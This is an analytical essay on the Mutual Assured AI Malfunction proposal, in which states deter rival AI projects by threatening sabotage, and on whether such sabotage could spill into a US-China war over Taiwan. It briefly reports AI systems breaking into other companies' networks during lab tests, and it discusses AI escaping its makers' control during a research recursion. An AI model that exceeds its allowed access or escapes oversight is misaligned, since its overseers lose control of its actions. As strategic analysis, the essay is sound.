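# Would sabotage-based deterrence of rival AI projects spill into a war over Taiwan?

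## The sabotage proposal and the dispute over Taiwan

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states competing to build advanced AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state making an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect rivals to sabotage its project, through anything from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They model MAIM on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate in kind. They argue that MAIM already describes the situation among the leading AI powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

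The United States and China are the leading AI powers, and they are also in dispute over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. If a large American data centre went offline, or a Taiwanese chip plant stopped work, while Chinese ships and aircraft were massing near the island, the US government would have to decide whether the cause was a broken cooling system, a Chinese attempt to slow an AI project, or the start of an invasion. If China had nothing to do with the failure, its government would have to guess what the United States would conclude. If the data centre were Chinese, the roles would be reversed.

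### The dispute

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23.3 million people, across a strait from mainland China. The US Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026) traces the dispute to the Chinese civil war. Japan ruled the island from 1895 until its defeat in 1945, when the Republic of China, which then governed the mainland, took over. In 1949 the Communist Party won the civil war and founded the People's Republic of China, and the defeated government retreated to Taiwan. The Kuomintang (KMT), the party that led that government, lifted martial law in 1987, and voters have elected the president directly since 1996.

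Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, although the People's Republic has never controlled it (Congressional Research Service, 2026, in a separate briefing on defence). President Xi Jinping says he wants to bring the island under Beijing's rule peacefully but refuses to rule out force, and the 2005 Anti-Secession Law authorizes force under certain conditions. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), asserts that the island is a sovereign country. The KMT, now the main opposition, favours engagement with Beijing and remains open to eventual unification with a democratic mainland.

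The United States moved its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan. Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which, as set out in the U.S. Code, commits the country to supply Taiwan with defensive arms and to maintain its own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. The Act treats even a boycott or an embargo as a threat to peace in the region, but it does not oblige the United States to fight. For decades presidents have refused to say whether they would, a policy known as strategic ambiguity, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation over Taiwan* describes. The policy gives Beijing a reason to be cautious without guaranteeing Taipei's defence. In a crisis, Chinese leaders would therefore have to infer American intentions from the actions of American forces and agencies, and from events such as the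 disabling of a Chinese data centre.

A crisis could take several forms. In a quarantine, Chinese coast guard and police vessels would inspect or turn back some traffic to Taiwan, and Beijing would present this as law enforcement in its own waters. In a blockade, China's navy and air force would close the island's ports and airspace, which most governments would regard as an act of war. China could also seize outlying islands that Taiwan governs, such as Kinmen and Matsu, which are close to the mainland coast and far from the main island. The gravest case is an invasion of Taiwan itself. A 2021 U.S. law commits the United States to keep the capacity to resist a fait accompli, meaning a Chinese conquest completed before American forces can respond effectively.

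A later statute, passed in 2024, is more closely tied to sabotage. It tells US officials to consult European governments on sanctions against China if China blockades or quarantines Taiwan, seizes its outlying islands, or launches a cyberattack that threatens civilian or military infrastructure there. The provision concerns only sanctions, but it lists such a cyberattack alongside a blockade. It could therefore cover a Chinese operation meant to slow an American AI project if the operation ran through Taiwanese power or communications networks.

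### The strait in late 2026

Donald Trump and Xi have met repeatedly in 2026 and their relations have warmed, but military pressure on Taiwan continues. In May, Xi warned that the two countries could "come into conflict" if Washington handled the Taiwan issue badly, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he again asked the United States to do the right thing on Taiwan, and called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Trump replied that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. This is long-standing American wording, but Beijing wants the stronger verb "oppose". After the September summit, Taiwan's deputy foreign minister said that Washington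 had not changed its policy, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

Taipei still has reason to worry. Trump has held back a $14 billion arms package, which he called "a very good negotiating chip" with China. It includes Patriot missiles, a radar system and an automated command system for the island's air defences, according to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026). But the administration's 2025 National Security Strategy, quoted in an earlier Congressional Research Service (2026) briefing, makes deterring a conflict over Taiwan a priority. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new US curbs on AI chips among the other things that could undo the US-China thaw.

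Chinese military activity near Taiwan has fluctuated. Chinese aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone, where it asks approaching aircraft to identify themselves, a record 3,764 times in 2025, according to CSIS's *Tracking China’s Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*. In the first half of 2026, the flights fell by about half while coast guard patrols increased (Zhang 2026, *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low*). Activity then picked up again. In November, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, flew 294 sorties, the highest monthly figure of the year but 27% below November 2025 (Connell 2026, *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*). Chinese naval vessels near the island averaged 7.67 a day, also the year's high, and Taiwan's defence minister said that a Chinese carrier group had practised keeping other forces out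 of parts of the Western Pacific.

China announced no named exercise that month. It sent the most aircraft, 49, on 2 November, without announcing a patrol, and it sent none on 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections. In *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, Yang (2026) concluded that the autumn surge was probably several overlapping operations, not one coordinated exercise. That analysis appeared on 23 November, weeks after the surge began, whereas officials judging a data-centre failure amid similar military activity might have only a day.

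None of this amounts to a crisis, but Taipei's annual review of the Chinese threat describes an increasingly unpredictable Beijing that is tightening its control of the air and sea around the island, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says 'unpredictable' China strengthens air and sea control nearby* (2026). The Pentagon's latest report on the Chinese military finds that it is still progressing towards Xi's 2027 goal for the force and its ability to fight over Taiwan, despite purges of its leadership, according to Erickson's review, *Latest Pentagon Report* (2026). Taiwanese politics may add to the strain. The DPP, the party Beijing trusts least, won 10 of 22 mayoralties and county posts in November, up from five in 2022. Ha thinks a DPP victory in the 2028 national elections is now more likely (*China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, 2026).

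### What an AI project consists of

A frontier AI project, one that trains the most capable models of its day, needs a lot of heavy equipment, starting with chips. Firms such as Nvidia design the specialized processors, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the best ones in its chip factories, or fabs. Other Taiwanese companies package the chips and build them into servers. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system alone relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

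The finished servers go into data centres, large buildings where many thousands of chips work together on one training run. Fast networks connect the chips, and cooling systems remove their heat. The largest sites draw as much electricity as a city, so a project also depends on substations, transmission lines and sometimes its own generators. A training run produces model weights, the long list of numbers that encodes what the model has learned. Because weights are data, the owner can keep spare copies elsewhere, but a thief can also copy them, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want states to guard them closely. The last component is the staff, whose knowledge of how to train such a model survives the loss of any building.

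These parts recover at different speeds. If one data centre were damaged, a project might lose its current training run and some months of work, but the company would still have its people, its earlier weights and perhaps other sites. Losing Taiwan's fabs would hold back every project that buys from them, possibly for years. Attacking them would also mean attacking the territory that the two powers are disputing.

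The United States and China also depend on Taiwan unequally. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that competition over AI has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, which wanted the island long before large language models existed. Chinese regulators are weighing a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made abroad. If China does without Taiwanese chips, it will have less to lose from a halt in production there. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize the American exposure and recommend making high-end AI chips in the United States.

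### Deterrence, prevention and escalation

Deterrence by denial discourages an opponent from acting by convincing it that the act would fail. Mobile anti-ship missiles on Taiwan, for example, are meant to convince Beijing that an invasion fleet would not get across. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible but threatens harm afterwards, such as sanctions or nuclear retaliation. MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the purest case of punishment, but much of its logic is denial, because a sabotaged project does not give its owner the dominance it was built to secure. A threat of nuclear retaliation works only as long as nobody has to carry it out, whereas a state that relies on sabotage might have to sabotage a rival's project, and do so again when the rival rebuilds.

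The United States and China may mean different things by "deterrence." The nearest Chinese term, *weishe*, also covers pressuring an opponent to act, which Western theorists call compellence. *Weishe on the Water* (Carraway, 2026) contrasts the Chinese and Western traditions and describes the Chinese navy as a main instrument of this broader coercion.

Sabotage under MAIM would normally be preventive, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas a preemptive attack responds to an attack the attacker believes is imminent. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some leaders to attack preventively if a rival is close to a decisive lead, and they cite two precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. But the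 United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The precedents are better evidence that governments consider preventive attacks than that they carry them out. During a Taiwan crisis, the victim might not be able to tell prevention from preemption, since the failure of a Chinese computing site could look the same whether the attacker wanted to delay an AI model or to blind the PLA before a battle.

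Escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, can be deliberate, accidental or inadvertent. It is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses a threshold, for example by answering a cyberattack with missiles. It is accidental when the leadership did not intend the event, as when malicious code spreads beyond its target or a unit fires without orders. It is inadvertent when a government intends an act but not the way the other side interprets it. American officials might approve the disruption of a Chinese data centre as a limited move in a contest over AI, without knowing that the PLA also relied on the site, and Beijing might take it for the start of a war. Better command and control helps prevent accidents but does little against inadvertent escalation, because the order was carried out exactly as given. The MAIM proposal acknowledges part of this difficulty. It asks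 states to agree on clear escalation ladders, and it lists defining thresholds and signalling intent among the "wicked problems" that technical work alone will not solve.

### Two directions of spillover

If China or the United States sabotaged the other's AI project, the victim might retaliate against something of military value, and either government might come to believe that a wider war was near. Taiwan is the most likely place for that war, and a government that expects it has a reason to move its forces first. The two countries could therefore end up fighting over the island even if neither wanted to when the sabotage began.

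The conflict could also begin over Taiwan. A government that has held off from sabotage for fear of starting a war has much less reason to hold back once war seems to be coming anyway. It may also want to deny the enemy any help AI could give in the fighting. If its hackers have already gained hidden access to the rival's networks, a practice called prepositioning, they may prefer to use that access before the defenders find it. The AI project would then be one more target in a conflict with older causes, which an agreement about AI alone would not remove.

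Defenders of MAIM argue that sabotage threats contain conflict, because a state that can set back a rival's AI project by limited means has less need to go to war over it. Critics reply that sabotage would not stay limited, because the victim cannot be sure of the attacker's purpose and AI projects share networks, power supplies and territory with assets that states will fight to protect. Sceptics of both views think attacks over AI are unlikely and would rather work on resilience, so that no single failure at a data centre or a fab could force a government to act.

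## The case that sabotage threats contain conflict

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that powerful states will threaten to attack a rival's data centres once that rival gets close to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. They say they are not advocating such attacks, but they think governments can manage the threats in a way that helps prevent a war.

### Why states would hold back

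The argument starts with what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, imagine such a state putting superhuman scientists and engineers to work on weapons, such as missile defences good enough to stop a nuclear retaliation. They worry more about speed than about any particular weapon, because a state that kept making breakthroughs faster than its rivals could soon dominate them. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure rivals; their example is an American promise to Russia. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says other governments would fear "trampling", the use of such an advantage to threaten their countries' survival. It notes that they might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent this, and a government willing to accept that risk would hardly hesitate to launch a cyberattack.

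Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of the proposal, doubt that either country could get that far ahead, because American and Chinese AI capabilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow quickly in an intelligence recursion, when AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave the example of a company with about 200 researchers that might suddenly have 100,000 AI researchers, each working at 100 times human speed. It is uncertain how far ahead this would put a country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement and production.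 But the argument requires only that a government fear such a lead, because it might not wait to see whether the sceptics were right.

The project would endanger other countries even if its owner meant well. During a recursion, people would supervise very little of the work, and the resulting system might escape its makers' control, which would threaten allies as much as enemies. A rival therefore has a motive for sabotage whether it expects the project to succeed or to go wrong. Officials can imagine a loss of control more easily now than when the proposal appeared, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their AI systems unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*).

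AI projects are hard to protect, too. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, and most AI companies have weak defences against a capable intelligence service. The supply of the best chips is also fragile. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that burying a large site would add years to its construction, during which rivals could sabotage the work or threaten something else the owner valued. The money would also come out of the budget for chips, so the owner might fall behind in the race.

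If all this is right, a government that bids for dominance must expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. It would pay for the project, alarm everyone else and gain nothing lasting, so it should prefer to compete in other fields, such as robotics or drones. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, and they think it can arise without a treaty as long as governments recognize their position. They are arguing against an American "Manhattan Project" for AI, which a US government commission recommended in 2024. Hendrycks calls that plan "extremely escalatory" and thinks it could not stay secret, because the data centre would be visible from satellites and people would notice the missing researchers.

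The step from vulnerability to restraint is the weakest, because a threat restrains only people who believe in it. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM works only if key decision-makers already accept it, and that someone may always be unaware of it. Even Hendrycks, whose paper presents MAIM as already in force, told Frazier and colleagues the same month that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think China was paying attention to the idea. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says the United States also lacks a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of its AI, and calls this a significant gap.

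### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the actions a state could take against a rival's AI project in an escalation ladder, from least to most severe. The lowest step is espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what the project is doing and how far it has got. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training of a model. Training runs often disappoint for ordinary technical reasons, so the owner may never learn that anyone interfered. As a precedent, they cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

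An overt cyberattack gives up this concealment. It might shut down a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant, and the owner would notice at once. The next step up is kinetic strikes, physical attacks on data centres or the plants that power them, which could kill people and would usually mean attacking a rival's home territory. Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes are probably unnecessary, or "pretty needless", as Hendrycks put it in the podcast, provided that states have good enough cyber weapons. The top step is broader hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues write that in dire circumstances states may climb "existing escalation ladders" or threaten assets that have nothing to do with AI.

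The United States and China already have an escalation ladder over Taiwan, which runs from sanctions and coast guard inspections through a blockade to an invasion. A government that had failed to stop a rival's AI project by cyber means could therefore turn to Taiwan without going beyond the separate ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues published. China might quarantine the island until Washington halted a training run, or the United States might threaten to release the arms that Trump is holding back. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss Taiwan mainly as a source of chips, and Hendrycks has said that an invasion would end the American advantage in computing power, but the top step of their ladder, as they describe it, is broad enough to include both threats.

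The risk of escalation beyond sabotage strengthens the deterrent, since a state that seeks dominance in AI could lose far more than a data centre. It also limits the proposal, because sabotage can keep a dispute over AI from spreading to Taiwan only while the lower steps of escalation work. If they fail, perhaps because the project has backups that the attacker did not know about, the attacker must give up or escalate elsewhere. Taiwan is an obvious place to do so, because Chinese ships and aircraft are near it almost every day.

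### How far the nuclear comparison goes

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold describes MAIM as a modern analogue of mutual assured destruction, a "grim equilibrium" that depends on credible threats of sabotage. Other critics object that sabotage lacks what makes nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and a clear culprit.

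Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the parallel with nuclear deterrence was only a teaching aid. They argue that MAIM does not need retaliation because it is preemption: a state disables a project that it sees as an imminent threat, whether or not the owner has attacked anyone. Much of this would strictly be prevention, since the owner might be years from being able to attack. They argue that MAIM does not need attribution either, because a government planning a bid for dominance has reason to hesitate if it expects somebody to wreck the project, even if it would never learn who did it. Nuclear deterrence has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades, but by their standard MAIM has to hold only for some years, until states can move to a system that they can verify.

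Hendrycks and Khoja's point about attribution is sound for deterring the project, but it does less to contain the conflict afterwards. The owner of a disabled data centre still has to decide how to respond, and if it cannot identify the attacker, it will probably suspect the rival whose forces are gathering near Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that, when other communication has failed, a state can use early acts of escalation to signal that a rival has crossed a line. The rival will understand this only if it knows that the failure was sabotage, who was responsible and what they objected to. Covert sabotage is the least provocative way to damage a project, but it conveys this information very poorly.

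States also use deterrence to protect their AI projects, which further complicates the case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares MAIM with a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues, in which states threaten to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure so that rival AI powers can coexist. *AI Security Priorities* likewise recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if anyone attacks its AI infrastructure. The United States would then be promising to punish the kind of act that MAIM expects it to tolerate. A Chinese government weighing sabotage would have to guess which policy applied, and whether the American response would stop at sanctions or extend to the Taiwan Strait.

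### Measures to keep sabotage limited

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the stalemate to need maintenance. They propose that the AI powers agree not to harden their largest data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. If one power began to build a fortified site, its rivals might attack early, believing they would soon lose the chance.

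Hendrycks goes further in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, arguing that making American AI companies secure against a superpower would take many years, drive away Chinese researchers the companies need, and probably make relations less stable. This is hard to reconcile with the proposal's advice to guard model weights closely. The two are consistent only if a company can keep its models from terrorists and rogue states while leaving itself open to Chinese intelligence, which few security officers would agree to attempt.

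Other measures aim to prevent misunderstanding and casualties. Governments would tell one another the steps of the ladder and their readiness to use them, so that the victim of a cyberattack on an AI project would not mistake it for the start of a war. They would improve their cyber weapons so that they had less need of missiles. They would also build large data centres far from cities, following the nuclear-era principle of "city avoidance", under which planners aimed weapons at military bases instead of population centres. Hendrycks extends the idea to power plants, because disabling one that also served a city would anger a rival much more.

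Inspection would help governments distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. The model for such inspection is the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to look for military deployments. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI inspector that would examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project was complying, without revealing trade secrets or classified material. They admit that this is speculative. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspection, because a government has little reason to open its data centres to a rival unless secrecy might invite an attack.

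### Whether the danger comes from the race

Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, and his colleagues warn that a government with poor intelligence about a rival's progress might attack too early. Arnold adds that a sudden breakthrough could catch rivals off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both points but blame these dangers on the race for superintelligence. They argue that without MAIM, states would be just as frightened and badly informed, and would have no understood steps between spying and war. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

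Rehman and colleagues also argue that a determined government would race regardless, since giving up its programme would be about as bad for it as losing the programme to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow such a government by forcing it to spend on protection. If it hardened its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have ample evidence of hostile intentions before they considered anything more drastic. That evidence would be much less clear during a confrontation over Taiwan, when a government might protect its data centres simply because it expected a war.

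Rendall and colleagues support part of this defence. They think that an AI race would itself make a Taiwan crisis more likely to escalate into war, so abandoning MAIM would not remove the danger. But they also write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States to avoid provoking a race. *Against racing to AGI* likewise argues that both deterrence and a race raise the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja's case is therefore strongest if a race is already under way and nobody can stop it. If governments can still avoid one, MAIM should be compared with mutual restraint, which would not require either side to threaten the other's data centres.

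### The measures in a Taiwan crisis

Suppose that Chinese ships have begun turning traffic away from Taiwan, American forces are moving towards the island, and US intelligence reports that a Chinese company has started an intelligence recursion. Neither government would be likely to admit the other's inspectors while it prepared to fight, so American officials would have to rely on their own intelligence, which can go badly wrong. In the spring of 2026, according to a CNN report that Biddle cites, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report, which falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Similar claims about a Chinese AI project might be even harder to resist if the two countries were already close to war.

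The governments could not count on talking either. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, regards these as voluntary confidence-building measures and points out that they have no means of verification or enforcement. They could still help in quieter times by letting officials explain what they would regard as an attack.

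A crisis channel also needs someone to answer it. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says Chinese officials do not want to talk to the United States until their top leaders have decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Yet American and Chinese experts in the same article warn that a government might have only minutes to decide whether an AI-driven cyber operation was an attack.

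One of them, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, so that a government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. This would be useful if an AI system really had malfunctioned. But a government that had ordered covert sabotage would have a strong reason to give the same explanation, and the other government would know that.

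Measures that the two countries had completed before war threatened would hold up better. An attack on a remote data centre would still endanger fewer people than an attack in a city. Officials who had learned the escalation ladder in peacetime would still know it, though they could no longer be sure that the other side meant to follow it. States with good cyber weapons would still have an alternative to missiles, but a cyberattack on a power plant might look like preparation for battle. An unhardened data centre, which reassures a rival in peacetime, would become an easy target if fighting began.

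Delay may offer the best chance of keeping the two disputes apart. Hendrycks and Khoja write that, on most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. A confrontation around Taiwan might reach its peak within days or weeks, so a government worried about a rival's project could often postpone sabotage until the ships had withdrawn. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, thinks that a recursion itself might take only days to weeks. If he is right, or if the recursion had begun well before the crisis, waiting could seem as dangerous as acting. Rendall and colleagues generally doubt that either power would go to war over the other's AI, but they think war would be much more likely if the rival's leading systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

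## The case that sabotage would not stay limited

Most critics of MAIM accept that a government might want to disable a rival's AI project. They doubt that threatening sabotage would stop the project, and they expect that attempting it would cause a bigger fight than the attacker planned. A threat that fails to deter can still lead to war, because a government that believes in its own threat may see its rival ignore it and then have to choose between an embarrassing retreat and an attack whose consequences it cannot control.

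### Coercion and the price of stopping

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), a RAND commentary published in the same month as the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state bidding for total dominance is the one coercing others. They expect opinion to catch up with the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

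Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observe that people currently regard training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Whether the conflict spreads depends on what the victim believes, even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about who would be in the wrong, because a government that thinks it has suffered an unprovoked attack will want to hit back.

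The RAND authors' other objection is that a state loses its programme whether it stops or suffers sabotage. For example, if a government values success at 100 points and thinks sabotage has a 70% chance of preventing it, racing is worth 30 points minus the cost of the project, while stopping is worth nothing. The expense of protecting the project, which Hendrycks and Khoja stress, makes racing less attractive but may not make it worse than stopping. To change the government's mind, its rival must make sabotage more reliable or threaten something besides the project, which would take the dispute beyond AI.

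*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) uses game theory to argue that fear of a shared catastrophe could not hold rivals back either. In the model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Whoever deploys first gets nearly all the benefit, but deployment may cause a catastrophe that reduces each player's payoff by D. In simplified form, if the probability of catastrophe is p, going first is worth L − pD and going second is worth F − pD, where L and F are the values of the two positions without a catastrophe. Going first is therefore better by L − F, however large D is, so the size of the catastrophe gives neither player a reason to wait. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". This region grows with D, because a worse catastrophe lowers the expected payoff from deployment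 without delaying anyone.

Tan is writing about AI accidents, but a war that ruined both countries would affect a government's decision to race in a similar way. A government that expects its rival to race anyway, and therefore expects a confrontation whatever it does, gains little safety by holding back. Sabotage is different because the loss falls mainly on the racer. Tan finds that a large enough private penalty (2D in the two-player model) can remove the suicide region. Tan has legal liability in mind, but by the same reasoning MAIM should probably rely more on well-aimed sabotage than on the fear of general war.

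The result assumes that both players are equally exposed to the catastrophe, that second place is worth almost nothing, and that the race has already started. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice players face before a race. In that model, mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

### Knowing when to act

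A state that wants to stop a rival's project must know when the project has become dangerous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later RAND essay, Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, since a rival that reached superintelligence first might be able to prevent the attack. Governments would therefore feel pressure to act early, when their evidence was weakest. The original commentary, which Mazarr quotes, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

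Arnold's article in AI Frontiers explains why the evidence would be poor. The proposal relies heavily on watching computing power, chips and data centres, but progress can also come from better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than the leading American ones, and senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. There are also many projects to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, some spread over several sites, and thinks Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate, although Chinese companies increasingly publish their models.

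A government could overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI progress. In one of Arnold's examples, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design and the government does nothing. A government that thinks underestimating its rival would be fatal will accept a greater risk of overestimating it. The rival can work this out and may decide to attack first.

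More spying would not necessarily reduce tensions, because the access a spy needs to monitor a project can also be used to steal from it. A government might also spread false information to make its AI look less advanced, and a rival that discovered this would have less reason to believe later reassurances.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that inspections and regular talks could clarify each state's red lines, the acts it has said or implied it will answer with force or another severe response. Their main candidate for a red line is an intelligence recursion, but a company could approach one by automating a little more of its research each month. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". Rendall and colleagues think the early stages have arguably begun, because so much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. If so, neither government has treated those stages as grounds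 for an attack, and it is hard to say which later step would lead to one.

### Whether sabotage would keep working

Nuclear retaliation would almost certainly devastate its target. Sabotage is much less dependable, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, because the owner of a damaged data centre can rebuild it or move the training run elsewhere. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MAIM may not require that many strikes, since a saboteur might have to disable only the leading project, and frontier computing is still concentrated in relatively few places. But if an attack only half succeeded, the project would carry on, and the attacker would have shown its hostility and perhaps lost its hidden access.

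In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask whether a state could sabotage a rival repeatedly. Defenders learn from each attack, so the attacker might eventually run out of usable methods. They list three precedents: Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear research, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of the targets could have retaliated with a nuclear arsenal comparable to China's or America's, so the precedents are little evidence of how a great power would respond.

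In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider what would follow if frontier projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, perhaps because AI systems found and fixed the weaknesses. Better security would remove the milder options and leave only the threat of a missile strike. One government might then suspect its rival of hiding a project, identify the wrong data centre as the site, and consider firing on it. The proposed agreement not to harden the largest sites might not prevent this, because ordinary improvements in computer security could have much the same effect without breaking the agreement.

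Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves further study as an alternative to racing, especially if an AI catastrophe or a decisive lead seemed imminent, because it could allow more time for safety research and diplomacy. They expect the benefit to be temporary, since algorithms and chips would keep improving and developers would eventually need fewer large data centres. They cannot say whether deterrence or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation, and they prefer international cooperation to both. Barnett and Scher, who want countries to build the means to halt AI development together, rate the risk of war as high both under threats of sabotage and under an American national project to win the race. They rate it as medium if governments continue to regulate AI companies lightly. These ratings are judgements, but they count against the claim that MAIM is safer than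 the situation it would replace.

Mazarr objects to MAIM's whole design. He argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to destroy the other's ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay vulnerable to attack. He would rather make AI projects able to survive an attack, as would Frelinger and Mueller in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026).

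### Threats against the saboteur

A state that threatens sabotage may face threats in return. In defending vague red lines, Hendrycks and Khoja write that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and that no rival has tested exactly where that line is. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar warning in the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy as a reason to doubt MAIM. If such a threat protects the American power grid, it might protect a data centre too. Chinese leaders might then accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war.

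The example therefore supports Hendrycks and Khoja on red lines but weakens their case on sabotage. If both governments believed the American threat, the data centres would be safe and MAIM would not restrain their owners. War becomes more likely if Beijing expects Washington to tolerate a limited attack while Washington expects Beijing never to launch one. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little, so American officials might mistake a serious warning for a bluff.

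Delaney also gives the usual reply, that China could start with small acts of sabotage to show it was serious, which would leave time to negotiate. But each demonstration would be an attack, and AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that the victim might take it as more serious than the attacker intended. The risk of misreading would be greatest with missiles, because China seems to have no way to strike the United States at long range that Americans would know was non-nuclear.

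### The stability–instability paradox

Nuclear weapons may also make sabotage look safer than it is. In 1961 the strategist Glenn Snyder argued that the more stable the nuclear balance is, the less stable peace becomes at lower levels of violence. If neither side can win a nuclear war, each may expect the other to do almost anything to avoid one, and may feel free to try a smaller attack. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox. A government might therefore disable a rival's AI data centre in the belief that nobody would risk a nuclear war over its loss.

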